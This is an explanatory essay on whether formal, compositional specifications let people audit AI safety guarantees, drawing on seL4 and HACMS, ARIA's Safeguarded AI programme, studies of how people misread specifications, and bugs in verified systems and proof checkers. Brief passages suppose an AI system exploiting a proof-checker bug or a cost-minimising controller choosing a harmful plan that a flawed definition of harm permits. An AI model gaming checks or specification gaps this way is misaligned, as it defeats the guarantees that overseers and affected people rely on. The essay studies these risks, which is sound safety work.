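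But a verified kernel makes it much easier to divide everything that runs on top of it. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how DARPA, the US defence research agency, used seL4 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. One test vehicle was Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. A red team, experts DARPA had asked to attack the vehicles, could take over the original software. Engineers then moved the software onto seL4 and split it into separate compartments. This time the red team started with control of one compartment, which ran ordinary camera software, but in six weeks they could not break out of it or disrupt the flight. ARIA treats HACMS as a demonstration of the principle behind its own cybersecurity work, but adds that the effort needed for proofs has historically scaled poorly with system size.

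Nobody had to verify the camera software. The engineers could assume it guarantees nothing, because the kernel limits what it can reach. The kernel enforces the helicopter's diagram, at least for memory and messages, whereas in the garage heat passed between the batteries although the wiring diagram showed no connection. This enforcement gives someone auditing the flight software a good reason to ignore the camera software, so they don't have to rely on the diagram alone.

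HACMS is strong evidence that dividing a system can limit the damage from an attack, but weaker evidence about audits, because the red team tried to break the software and did not look for errors in its specification. Parts of the new software were also verified as well as separated, so we can't tell how much the division contributed on its own.

### What changes when proof is cheap?

*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a project with Anthropic's partner Theorem. Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after finding and patching bugs. These properties are usually narrower than the full correctness that Klein and colleagues proved for seL4, so one can't compare the two projects library by library. Still, proofs on this scale would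 previously have taken experts years.

Engineers have often divided a system because the computer, or the person guiding it, could not handle the whole. If AI can find a proof about the whole system without using too many resources, they no longer need to divide it for that reason. Division would probably still help machines. ARIA wants many AI agents to search for proofs in parallel, and wants its software to check a new fact without rechecking everything else. Both are easier if the system comes in parts.

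Auditors would still have a reason to divide systems even if machines could produce proofs quickly, because faster proof doesn't help a person read a specification any faster. ARIA observes that AI already produces software, models and designs faster than existing methods can audit them. Faster proof could add to the backlog, because each new proof comes with a specification that somebody ought to read.

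How much an auditor has to read depends on the property. One result in Anthropic's project concerns a library for RISC-V chips, a type of processor with an open design. Single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That statement would be about as long for a library ten times larger. An auditor can read it without dividing the library into parts, and mainly has to consider its conditions, such as whether real programs run several threads at once or whether an attacker could send a larger input.

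For properties like this, easy proofs make the strong version of the necessity claim less plausible, since people can read a useful guarantee about a large program without a compositional specification. The auditor's reason still applies when the specification itself has to be long. For example, a guarantee that an AI system will not cut off a hospital's power requires a model of the grid, which would be just as long if proofs were easier.

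Making proofs easier to produce may also help with dividing systems. Even the small pipeline in HAMR's worked example led to 111 proof conditions, which would discourage many engineers from writing contracts at all. If the early success of HAMR's developers with AI agents holds up for larger systems, engineers could choose the division that is easiest to read, even when it is not the easiest to prove.

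### How ARIA's programme changed

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is the largest attempt so far to put compositional world models into practice. When the programme began in 2024, ARIA wanted to show that frontier AI could be economically valuable in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", a verified layer between the AI system and the world. The programme had three areas: modelling tools, machine learning and applications.

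In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area and moved the £18 million reserved for it into the tools. ARIA says it did this because AI had progressed faster than expected and international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. It now aims to make society more resilient, for example through secure software and infrastructure. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

The change gave compositional modelling a larger role. Because ARIA expects AI agents to be the heaviest users of the tools, it wants to store models, specifications and proofs as structured objects that machines can search and combine, rather than as text files. If two agents make incompatible changes, the software should identify the constraint they violate, not just list the lines that differ. People would view the content through separate tools, which could present it as text or as a diagram.

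This could help auditors, because a tool can show each expert only the relevant part of a model. But the auditor then reads only a view of the model, and even a careful auditor won't notice if that view leaves something out. So the legibility of ARIA's specifications will depend on this layer as much as on their compositional structure.

ARIA is also more modest about some world models than about software. It suggests that in climate modelling, epidemiology and macroeconomics, where the evidence is mixed and the causes are uncertain, the aim may have to shift from showing a model is correct to showing it is consistent. A consistent model can still be wrong about the world, so domain experts would have even more to check.

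### The tools so far

Some of the programme's output is mathematics, such as the double operadic theory of systems by Libkind and Myers. Their example connects two counters with two states each. It can show how the theory works, but not whether the theory makes a large model easier to audit.

CatColab, from the Topos Institute, is software for building formal models collaboratively. It is meant to let people work with different kinds of models in one environment. ARIA lists it among the works behind the programme's thinking but does not give the size of any model built with it.

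The programme also has a public notebook, on a site run by the research lab Ink & Switch. In a September post, ARIA (2026) explains a modelling language it is investing in, stochastic dynamic coloured Petri nets. An ordinary Petri net consists of places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which move them. The post's first example is a pedestrian traffic light with two places, red and green, two transitions and one token. The net records what can happen and in what order, but not how long anything takes or how likely it is.

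The extended language adds this information. Tokens carry data, such as the expiry date of a food product, and a condition on a transition can use the data, for instance to stop the shipment of products that expire within a year. The data can also change continuously while a token waits, as when a machine wears out. Transitions happen after random delays, whose average length can depend on the data. Suppose a van breaks down at an average rate of 0.01 times a day and goes in for maintenance at a rate of 0.09 times a day. If both delays follow the usual exponential distribution, the chance that the breakdown comes first is

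0.01 / (0.01 + 0.09) = 10%.

An expert can check small parts of such a net separately. Suppose a modeller writes that food loses freshness at the rate k·e^(−T/10), where T is the temperature in degrees Celsius. The types all match, but the minus sign makes the food keep about seven times longer at 20 degrees than at 0. A food scientist could find this error without understanding the rest of the supply chain.

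ARIA uses three larger examples to show the range of systems the language can represent: a supply chain for industrial gas, a fleet of trucks and a semiconductor factory. These are much closer to the intended applications than a traffic light. But the necessity claim is about auditing, and representing a factory in the language doesn't guarantee that people can audit the result.

Better auditing is one of the programme's aims, but ARIA's May 2026 thesis reports no test in which outside experts audited a model built with any of these tools, and nobody appears to have published one since. There is therefore no direct evidence yet on whether people can audit compositional world models of a realistic size.

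An older hospital study suggests what such a test might find. Wilson Mertens, Avrunin and colleagues (2012) interviewed staff from several professions to build a formal model of how a cancer centre orders and gives chemotherapy. The model had 467 steps, 207 of which dealt with 59 kinds of exceptional situation. To check the part about treatment plans, the researchers then watched people at work and interviewed them again. They found 82 omissions: 35 ordinary steps, 16 exceptional situations and 31 steps in response to them.

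Errors in chemotherapy fell significantly during and after the project. Staff also changed their procedures as they discovered ambiguities, so checking the model may account for only part of the improvement. The team found the omissions by comparing the model with what people did. An auditor who read only the 467 steps would have found the omissions much harder to detect, however well the model was divided, because the missing steps were not in any of its parts.

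## Do people understand specifications better when they are divided into parts?

The chemotherapy researchers had to discover steps missing from their model. Much of an auditor's work is the more basic task of understanding what a specification requires. If attention is as limited as the necessity claim assumes, dividing the specification into parts should make this task easier. Researchers have tested this prediction since the 1990s, but mostly with small examples and inexperienced readers.

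### A telephone directory in three versions

Finney, Fedorec and Fenton (1997) ran the most direct test in *The effects of structure on the comprehensibility of formal specifications*. They wrote three versions of a specification for a company telephone directory, all with the same meaning, comments and notation. The specifications were in Z, a language that uses set theory and logic and arranges specifications in blocks called schemas. The 65 participants were computing students who had just finished about 40 hours of teaching in Z. Each student got one version and had an hour to answer 20 questions, which involved finding a line, explaining a symbol, describing a line's purpose or adding a feature.

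| Version | Length | Students | Average score out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large schema | 121 lines | 23 | 20.5 |
| Six main schemas of about 20 lines | 159 lines | 23 | 26.7 |
| Eighteen smaller schemas | 165 lines | 19 | 27.5 |

Dividing the large schema into six raised the average by about six points, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.023). Dividing it further, into 18, added less than a point (p = 0.76). Finney and colleagues conclude that schemas much shorter than 20 lines have no apparent advantage. But with so few students, the data are compatible with anything from a five-point loss to a seven-point gain, so we can't tell whether six schemas or 18 are better.

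This is good evidence that structure helps, but it also shows that structure is far from enough, since students with a divided version still got less than half the marks even though the directory fits on a few pages. The questions also measured legibility more than auditability, because none of the four kinds of question required students to find a mistake in the specification.

Finney and colleagues note that the evidence for dividing program code is weaker. In the few studies of industrial programs they cite, larger modules tended to have fewer faults. This is a problem for the necessity claim, because its supporters rely heavily on the success of modular software.

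### Hiding detail and scattering it

Dividing a specification into parts has two opposite effects on readers, which *Expressiveness and Understandability Considerations of Hierarchy in Declarative Business Process Models* (2015) calls abstraction and fragmentation. Abstraction helps readers because they can ignore parts that are irrelevant to their question. But division also separates related facts, and this fragmentation means readers have to find one fact, remember it while looking for the other, and then work out what they imply together.

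Both effects could occur in the telephone directory specification. Someone with a question about one operation might need to read only a 20-line schema instead of searching through the 121 lines of the undivided version. But the division also required some repetition, so reading the whole specification meant reading 159 lines, almost a third more.

Schreiber, Abbad-Andaloussi and Weber (2024), in *On the cognitive and behavioral effects of abstraction and fragmentation*, tracked people's eyes while they read a model of a logistics process with 41 activities in six fragments. Participants judged eight statements about how two activities were related, for instance whether both could happen at the same time. The two activities were in the same fragment for some statements and in different fragments for others.

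People understood less when the two activities they had to relate were in different fragments, and their eye movements and own ratings indicated a higher mental load. They also took longer to find the activities and then to work out how they were related. Fragmentation affected working out the relationship more than it affected the search, so a tool that highlights the relevant activities would probably solve only the smaller part of the problem.

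However, Schreiber and colleagues compared two kinds of question about one divided model and did not test an undivided version. Activities that are far apart in a process may be harder to relate even in an undivided model. The experiment shows which questions are hard in a divided model, but not how much of the difficulty comes from the division.

Finney and colleagues describe a 1994 study by Mitchell and others that comes closer to comparing versions. Mitchell's group rewrote a published Z specification to separate what the system does from how it presents this to users. They concluded that the system as a whole was easier to understand from the new version, but its individual parts were easier to understand from the original. If this is typical, the best way to divide a specification depends on what the auditor wants to know, and a specification with many kinds of auditor may need to be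 divided in several ways.

Software researchers use the term "delocalized plan" for a purpose that a program achieves through code in distant places. The valve's opening rule, which depended on files 3, 11 and 17, is an example from a specification. Someone who reads only file 3 could miss the rest of the rule, because they may find that file perfectly clear and have no reason to look further or ask for help.

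### Why the results are mixed

Experiments on hierarchy have had conflicting results, as these opposite effects would suggest. *Assessing the understandability of UML statechart diagrams with composite states* (Cruz-Lemus, Genero and colleagues, 2009) reports five experiments on diagrams that show a system's possible states and the transitions between them. A composite state is a box that groups several related states, so it is a simple form of hierarchy. The participants were students and, in one experiment, professionals with an average of two years' experience in this kind of modelling. They answered questions about diagrams with or without composite states.

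No single experiment was conclusive, so Cruz-Lemus and colleagues combined the results of all five, which were still not conclusive. Composite states seemed to help people acquire knowledge from the diagrams, but there was little sign that they helped people understand or remember the diagrams. In an earlier experiment by the same group, 38 students answered questions about one system drawn with no composite states, with one level of them, or with composite states inside others. The diagram with no composite states was the easiest to understand.

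*Investigating the Effects of Modularization in Business Process Models* combined a survey with an eye-tracking study and found that the way modellers divided a process made no difference to how well people understood it. In the survey, nested subprocesses led to a higher mental load than other kinds of division. After similarly inconclusive findings, Reijers and Mendling suggested that the effect of division on understanding might depend on whether a question concerns one part or several. Schreiber and colleagues later tested this idea.

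Small diagrams may be another reason. The diagrams in the five experiments had only 10 to 25 states, so there was little detail to hide, but readers still had to deal with any scattering. Hiding detail should help far more in a model with 10,000 states. This is consistent with the necessity claim, but the experiments can't confirm it because none used a large model.

### Could interfaces reduce the cost of scattering?

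The experiments so far tested the effect of dividing a text or diagram into parts, but not the effect of making it compositional. An auditor of a compositional specification should be able to answer many questions about several parts from their interfaces alone, as the battery's auditor can with the limiter's contract. Good contracts might therefore remove much of the difficulty that fragmentation causes.

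The logistics model had something like typed interfaces. Its fragments shared data objects, and a fragment could start only when these were in the right state. For example, scanning a container could begin once its state was "lifted". But participants had to relate activities inside two fragments, so they could not find the answer from the interfaces alone.

None of these experiments tested whether contracts help, which would require asking questions about several parts and giving contracts to only some of the readers. None of them used string diagrams or another categorical notation either, so the claim that such diagrams are easy to read rests mostly on the experience of researchers who already use them.

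### Short specifications are hard to validate too

People make many mistakes even with very small specifications, although the argument for necessity starts from the difficulty of large ones. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* using signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions on measured quantities over time, such as a robot's speed staying below 5 for the next ten seconds.

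Siu and colleagues showed 62 adults a series of game positions, each with a specification that limited what a team of robots could do. The robots had to capture a flag and bring it home without meeting an opponent. Participants judged whether every plan the specification allowed would win, some allowed plan would lose, or no plan could satisfy the specification. This is close to an auditor's task, because an auditor also judges whether a formal specification rules out everything people want it to rule out.

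Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so approving every one would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards approval. They were usually right about valid specifications, but were wrong more than half the time about specifications that allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan.

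The 13 participants who were familiar with formal methods tended to score somewhat higher than the others, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Asking experienced auditors how sure they are may therefore reveal little about whether they have missed something.

Layout made no measurable difference. The specifications appeared as formulas, decision trees, or English text with each condition on its own line and nested conditions indented. People tended to prefer the English version but did no better with it. The specifications contained only 17 to 49 symbols, and Siu told MIT News that they were "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system".

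The specifications had hardly any parts, so limited attention to many parts can't explain these results. The difficulty seems to be that a short rule can allow a huge number of behaviours, and the auditor has to think of the bad ones. A contract is also a short rule that may allow many behaviours, so auditors of compositional specifications will face the same problem in each part. Suppose ten parts each contain one serious error, and auditors find each error with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. The chance that they find all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An undivided specification with ten errors would have the same problem, so this isn't an argument against division, but division can solve the problem only if it makes each error much easier to find.

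Researchers who call formal specifications interpretable have rarely checked whether other people can interpret them. Siu and colleagues reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about temporal logic. Three cited research on people to support the claim, and none tested whether anyone besides the authors could interpret the specifications.

### Drawing examples

A natural remedy is to have people work through concrete examples. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested this in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, using a simpler game and 55 adults, most of them from the general public. A robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming too close to a stationary opponent. Participants judged ten specifications as valid or invalid.

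One group only read the specifications. The other two groups had to draw possible runs of the robot before they answered. They had to draw three winning runs that satisfied the specification to call it valid, or one losing run that satisfied it to call it invalid. For one of these groups, software also checked that each run satisfied the specification.

The group that only read was right 62% of the time, compared with 66% for the group that drew runs and 67% for the group whose runs the software checked. These differences were not statistically significant, although drawing runs roughly doubled the time people spent. Overall accuracy was 65%, and guessing would have given 50%. Accuracy in the earlier study was 45%, but participants there had three answers to choose from, so 65% isn't necessarily an improvement.

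The drawings may not have helped because three winning runs show only that the robot can win, while an auditor needs to know whether it can lose. People who wrongly approved an invalid specification had often correctly drawn runs that satisfied it. One participant described the more promising approach of imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught.

Many people also misunderstood what the specifications allowed. In the group without software checks, 34% of the runs broke the specification they were supposed to satisfy.

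### A rule that holds only once

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen et al., 2022) studies how people misread formulas in linear temporal logic, which describes a system as a sequence of moments. The project began after two of the researchers attended a talk in which a roboticist introduced the logic and made a mistake that no one else in the audience noticed.

In this logic, X means "at the next moment" and G means "at every moment from now on". One of the formulas in the study was

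Red ⇒ X(X(X(Red))).

The formula means that if the red light is on now, it will be on again three moments later. It applies only at the start because it has no G, but many people read it as "whenever the red light is on, it will be on again three moments later".

This mistake could be dangerous in the charging station. Compare these two rules:

hot ⇒ X(off)
G(hot ⇒ X(off))

Suppose the station behaves like this, and continues in the same way forever:

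| Tick | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | cool | hot | hot | hot |
| Charger | on | on | on | on |

The rule without G is satisfied because it requires something only if the battery is hot at tick 0, which it isn't. The rule with G is broken because the battery is hot at tick 1 and the charger is still on at tick 2. An auditor who overlooks the missing G would approve a specification that lets the station charge a hot battery forever.

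Four of the 29 researchers in the study, all of whom had seen the logic before, misread the red-light formula in this way. Each researcher saw only three of the five reading questions, so these four were probably about a quarter of those who saw the formula. Another common mistake was to miss that "x until y" guarantees that y will eventually happen. About half of a class of 57 students made this mistake.

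Writing formulas was harder than reading them. Students in that class got 23% of their answers wrong when they translated formulas into English, and 47% wrong when they translated English into formulas. The researchers got 15% and 28% wrong. If AI systems write the formulas and people only check them, people will have the easier task. But an error rate of 15% among researchers is still high for single formulas.

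Splitting a specification into parts won't help with a mistake inside a single formula, but fixed rules for combining the parts might. In the contracts of Capucci and Myers, a guarantee automatically applies at every tick as long as the assumptions hold, so nobody can forget to write the operator G ("always"). The reader has to learn this convention only once.

An auditor's knowledge of the subject can also cause errors. *Evaluating formal specifications* (Vinter, 1998) tested whether people reason about Z with the same biases as about ordinary language. According to Siu and colleagues, Vinter found that trained computer scientists often did. When a specification mentioned things in the real world, participants tended to rely on what they knew about those things instead of what followed from the text. This could be a problem for ARIA's plan to have domain experts audit world models. A grid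 engineer may notice that a model of a transformer is unrealistic, but may also assume that the model includes a safety feature that every real transformer has.

### Choosing among specifications that AI wrote

*Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) studies an increasingly common task in which a person describes what they want in English, an AI system writes a formal version, and the person has to decide whether to accept it. The paper's tool, PICK, gets several candidates and computes concrete cases on which they disagree. The person accepts or rejects each case, and PICK drops a candidate once it conflicts with two of these judgments.

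One of their tasks used regular expressions, a compact notation for describing strings of characters. It asked for words made only of the letters a and b, at least two letters long, with a b in every even position. One of the candidates was

((a|b)b)+

which means "one or more pairs, each consisting of any letter and then a b". It looks right, but it accepts only words with an even number of letters, so it rejects "aba". Nineteen of the 50 people who had to choose by reading the candidates picked this one. A person who saw "aba" could accept it without understanding the notation at all, and that would count against the faulty candidate.

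Prasad and colleagues ran this comparison on four tasks with regular expressions and three with access policies, which state who may do what with which files or machines. AI wrote some of the candidates, and the researchers wrote others with deliberate, plausible mistakes. Each group had 50 people recruited online. The percentages are the share of people who got each task right.

| Task | Read the candidates | Judged cases, with candidates visible | Judged cases only |
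|---|---|---|---|
| Words of a and b | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Times of day | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Calendar dates | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Accounting documents | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Student grades | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Servers and firewalls | 46% | 60% | 64% |

People who judged cases did better on every task than people who only read the candidates. On five of the seven tasks, the advantage was statistically significant for at least one of the two groups that judged cases. Among people who judged cases, also seeing the candidates made no significant difference. In the task on calendar dates, all the candidates were wrong, but most people who only read them failed to reject them all.

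Another 50 people, who were not assumed to know temporal logic, judged cases for three tasks from earlier studies. They ended up with the right formula 56% of the time, compared with 43% and 44% for the trained participants in those studies. The comparison is a little unfair to the trained participants, who had to write the formulas themselves.

Hurley and colleagues found no clear benefit from examples that people drew themselves, while Prasad and colleagues found a large benefit from examples that a computer chose. The tasks were too different for a strict comparison, but the contrast makes sense because people tend to think of cases that confirm what they already believe, and PICK selects cases on which the candidates disagree.

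PICK's cases come mainly from disagreements among the candidates, so they are less likely to reveal an error that all the candidates share. If every candidate specification of the garage left out the heat that passes between the batteries, no case would include it. Prasad and colleagues also kept the policies small, because realistic ones would have overwhelmed readers. That is a reason to expect judging cases to have a larger advantage when specifications are long, but they did not test any long ones. There seems to be no comparable experiment on people who review AI-written proofs.

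### An experiment on the necessity claim

The necessity claim is about what happens as specifications grow, so no experiment at a single size can test it. Researchers would need specifications of, for example, 5, 50 and 500 pages, each in three versions:

- an undivided version
- a version in short modules that can refer to one another freely
- a compositional version with typed interfaces, contracts and a wiring diagram

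The modular version is included to separate the benefit of short parts from the benefit of interfaces. A computer should check that all three versions of a specification mean the same thing, and the versions should have equally good names and comments. Finney and colleagues found in an earlier experiment that meaningful variable names help people understand Z, so careless naming could easily distort the comparison.

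The researchers would then plant errors. Some should lie within one part, and some in how the parts fit together. Others should be omissions, such as the missing heat in the garage. It's hard to predict how interfaces would affect the search for omissions. A list of inputs might prompt an expert to ask what else could affect the battery, or might lead them to assume the list is complete. Some specifications should contain no errors, because otherwise an auditor who objects to everything would get a perfect score.

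Auditors should get time in proportion to the specification's length, and teams should audit the longest specifications, because the total work grows with length even in a perfectly compositional system. The necessity claim predicts that the share of errors auditors find will fall sharply with size for the undivided version and stay roughly level for the compositional one. Compositional structure does not solve the problem if the share falls equally for both versions, and it is not necessary at these sizes if the share stays level for both.

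All the groups would also need the best tools available, including software that searches for revealing cases. Otherwise, the experiment could show only that composition is better than reading an undivided text without tools, and few people would audit 500 pages that way.

The participants should be people who might do these audits, such as grid engineers. In the telephone directory experiment, the benefit of division was about 0.7 standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, a study needs about 16/d² people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations. The experiment would therefore need about 33 people per group to detect a benefit of the same size, and about 130 to detect one half as large. Researchers could manage with fewer if each expert audited several specifications. AI systems could now write most of the versions and plant the errors cheaply,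 so the main expense would be the experts' time.

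## What must still be trusted after every part has been audited?

Even if auditors found every planted error in such an experiment, a certificate for the finished system could still mislead them. It would show that the system meets its specification relative to a world model, but not that the specification forbids the right things or that the model resembles the world. The trusted base includes everything that the certificate does not check but that must be right for it to mean what people think it means.

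For a guarantee that an AI system will not cut off a hospital's power, the trusted base includes:

- the meaning of basic terms, such as "power cut" and "harm"
- the match between the specification and what people wanted
- the accuracy of the model of the grid
- the tools that checked the proof, and the boundary with software and hardware that nobody has verified

ARIA expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose a controller has a 10% chance of a dangerous bug in its code and, independently, a 5% chance of a dangerous error in its specification. The chance of at least one is about 14.5%. A proof rules out the coding bug, leaving the 5% chance of a specification error. The controller is much safer, but easier proofs also mean that more controllers get certified. Among 1,000 certified controllers,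 about 50 would have a dangerous specification error, compared with an average of 0.5 among ten.

Some theorems need hardly any trust of this kind. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) recounts that Anthropic produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. Nobody has to read those lines to know what they prove, which is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. Mathematicians have agreed for centuries on what that means, but nobody has such a short and settled statement of what it means for a power grid to be safe.

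### Bugs in verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs. Each keeps copies of the same data on several computers. The researchers read the code, tested it under bad conditions such as lost messages, and found 16 bugs.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
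|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server accepted a duplicate message and overwrote new data with old |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Specification | 2 | A test checked the wrong variable and could never fail |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

Fonseca and colleagues searched the verified systems for more than eight months, specifically including the protocols, the rules by which the computers agree on the data, and found no protocol bugs. In four comparable systems without proofs, users and developers had reported 12 protocol bugs in a single year. So the proofs seem to have worked for the parts they covered. Fonseca and colleagues explain that verified code can break a verified property only if the code has an error and the specification or the verifier has a matching one.

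Most of the 11 bugs in the connecting code came from false assumptions about a neighbouring part. For example, Chapar's protocol assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent updates through a service that can lose or duplicate messages. In contract terms, no other part guaranteed what the protocol assumed. Nine of these bugs could make servers crash or hang. The code at such boundaries is typically only a few hundred lines long, so auditors could read it carefully.

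One of the two specification bugs is harder to classify. IronFleet's servers recognised repeated requests and carried out each request only once, but the specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered server still passed verification. The developers replied that the specification was meant to capture linearizability, a standard property that, as they understood it, doesn't require servers to carry out each request exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues thought most users would expect it to. Experts had understood the same basic term in two ways, and no proof could have settled which was right.

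Composition helped expose this gap. The researchers combined the server's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that a single operation could set the counter to any value. It is easier to see that this behavior is wrong than to notice a missing condition in the server's specification.

The study covered only three research prototypes, and the researchers concentrated on source code and specifications, so they may have missed bugs elsewhere in the trusted base. Later work found a similar pattern, though. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, describes 13 vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries with formally verified code. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Bhargavan (2026), writing for the libraries' developer, stresses in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that documentation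 has to state precisely what a proof covers and what it assumes. Auditors need this information to identify the code they still have to check.

The same happened with a verified version of zlib, a data compression library. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes running it about 105 million times in search of failures. The verified code had no memory errors, but two bugs lay outside what the proofs covered. One was a buffer overflow, a serious kind of memory error, in the runtime software that Lean programs depend on.

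### Can the proof checker be wrong?

Even a small proof checker must be trusted. According to the Lean project (2026), Lean's trusted core is a small kernel, and anyone can build an independent kernel to check the same proofs.

This makes errors less likely but doesn't rule them out. In July 2026 someone published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Both Lean's kernel and an independent one accepted it, according to a notice on the security website Openwall (2026). Three days later a researcher traced it to a bug in the kernel. In September Trail of Bits showed a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that exploited another bug, for which a patch was already available.

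If two checkers each have a one in 1,000 chance of accepting a false proof, and their errors are independent, the chance that both accept it is one in a million. The July case is a reason not to assume independence. An AI system that searches hard for anything a checker will accept might also find such a bug without anyone intending it. The checker is still probably the easiest part of the trusted base to improve, because it is small and public, and everyone who uses it benefits from a repair.

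A checker is rarely the only tool involved. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a way to verify cryptographic code written in Rust. One tool translates the code into Lean, libraries of specifications state what it should do, and AI provers find the proofs. Lean's kernel checks the proofs, so nobody has to trust the provers. But the proofs are about the Lean translation, so if the translation or the libraries contain an error, a correct proof may not show that the Rust code does what it should.

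### A specification that is satisfied and still wrong

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) studies how to turn what a user wants into statements that a computer can check. Suppose someone asks an AI system to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. They may want to keep one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or to drop every number that occurs more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. A formal statement can specify which result is correct, but Lahiri writes that "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user", meaning that only the user can tell whether the statement matches what they wanted.

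One of Lahiri's examples is a specification that the language model GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the common elements of two lists, a and b. If r is the result, the specification requires two things:

x ∈ r ⇒ x ∈ a and x ∈ b
r contains no duplicates

Expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list contains no wrong elements and no duplicates. Replacing ⇒ with ⇔ fixes this by requiring r to contain every common element.

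To catch such errors, Lahiri proposes two measures that need only examples of inputs and outputs. A specification is sound if it accepts the right outputs, and complete if it rejects wrong ones. For example, if a = [1, 2, 3] and b = [2, 3, 4], the right result is [2, 3]. Of the four wrong results [], [2], [2, 4] and [2, 2, 3], the original specification rejects only the last two, so it scores 50% for completeness on this test. The corrected one rejects all four. In the full evaluation, these measures revealed three specifications that experts had mislabelled and two that were inconsistent because of copying errors.

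The measures depend on someone knowing the right output and thinking of realistic mistakes. Both are easy for short lists but much harder for a power grid in an unprecedented storm, where engineers may disagree about which hospital should lose power first. Lahiri acknowledges that results so far come mostly from self-contained functions, and that it isn't clear what such a specification should look like for something like a machine learning pipeline.

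Even a theorem that looks complete can leave out a program's main purpose. The Lean project reports that an AI system converted zlib to Lean and proved, for any data d within a size limit,

decompress(compress(d)) = d.

Two programs that return their input unchanged would also satisfy this equation, although they compress nothing. The AI-written version also passed a test suite, which such programs would presumably have failed. An auditor who saw only the theorem would have to notice that it does not require the compressed data to be smaller.

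### When a basic term is wrong

Everyone agrees on what "common element" means for lists, but Dalrymple and colleagues describe "harm" as vague because people disagree about borderline cases. Modellers still have to choose a definition. Suppose the modellers of a power grid count a person as harmed by a power cut only if they need hospital treatment within 24 hours. Their definition would miss people who fall ill three days later because a long power cut spoiled the insulin in their fridges.

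In a compositional specification, hundreds of contracts might use this definition, and all of them would inherit the mistake. The wiring check would not reveal it. If one part guarantees that it causes no harm and the next part assumes this, the check has to establish only that

no harm ⇒ no harm,

which is true whatever "harm" means. As long as the proofs use the word only as a name, someone could replace its definition with a completely different one and every check would still pass.

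A shared definition also has advantages, since auditors can examine it once and repair it in one place. Suppose a definition has a 5% chance of a serious error. If 300 teams each write their own, 15 will be wrong on average, and at least one almost certainly will be. If they all use one shared definition, there is a 95% chance that none of the 300 contracts has this error and a 5% chance that all of them do.

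Whether parts share a definition matters most for backups. Suppose each definition of harm has a 5% chance of being wrong. If a controller and its monitor use separate definitions with independent errors, both are wrong only 0.25% of the time. If they share one, both are wrong 5% of the time, and the monitor will miss the same harms as the controller. It therefore makes sense to spend far more audit time on a few basic definitions than on an ordinary part, and to define harm differently for the backup.

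Small errors in a definition are more dangerous when the AI system is capable. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this as Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people or machines optimise for it. Suppose a grid controller can choose among 1,000 plans, ten of which are harmful, and the definition rules out nine of those. A controller that picked at random from the 991 permitted plans would choose the remaining harmful one about 0.1% of the time. But if that plan is the cheapest, perhaps because it skips an expensive precaution, a controller that minimises cost will always choose it.

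A specification could avoid defining harm by forbidding the AI system to do anything it believes is harmful. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a verifier would then need a reliable way to extract the system's beliefs, which is difficult if the system is a black box.

### Terms that a neural network defines

A specification may also leave a basic term to a neural network, like the one that decides who counts as "injured" and may overlook a concussion. A verifier can bound how often the network reports an injury, but people care about how often injuries happen. The two are related by

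P(injury) ≤ P(network reports an injury) + P(injury that the network misses).

Suppose the verifier proves that the first term on the right is at most 1%, and the second is estimated from tests to be about 0.1%. The real bound is then about 1.1%, but only the 1% comes from a proof. The 0.1% depends on whether the test cases resemble the situations the controller will bring about. If the tests included few injuries in the dark, and the controller saves energy by switching off street lights, the network could miss injuries far more often than it did in the tests.

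Auditors can't read the network, but they could compare it with a second one and examine the cases where the two disagree. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly suggest using AI to find cases that distinguish two candidate specifications. Like PICK, this method would probably miss a mistake that both networks share. For example, both might ignore injuries in the dark because they learned from the same daytime images.

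More training data may not solve the problem either. Dalrymple and colleagues note that when methods infer what people want from their behaviour or feedback, most sources of data can't narrow the possibilities to one answer, even in unlimited amounts. The learned model is also usually uninterpretable, so nobody can read it to check which of those answers it contains.

### Readable or accurate models of people

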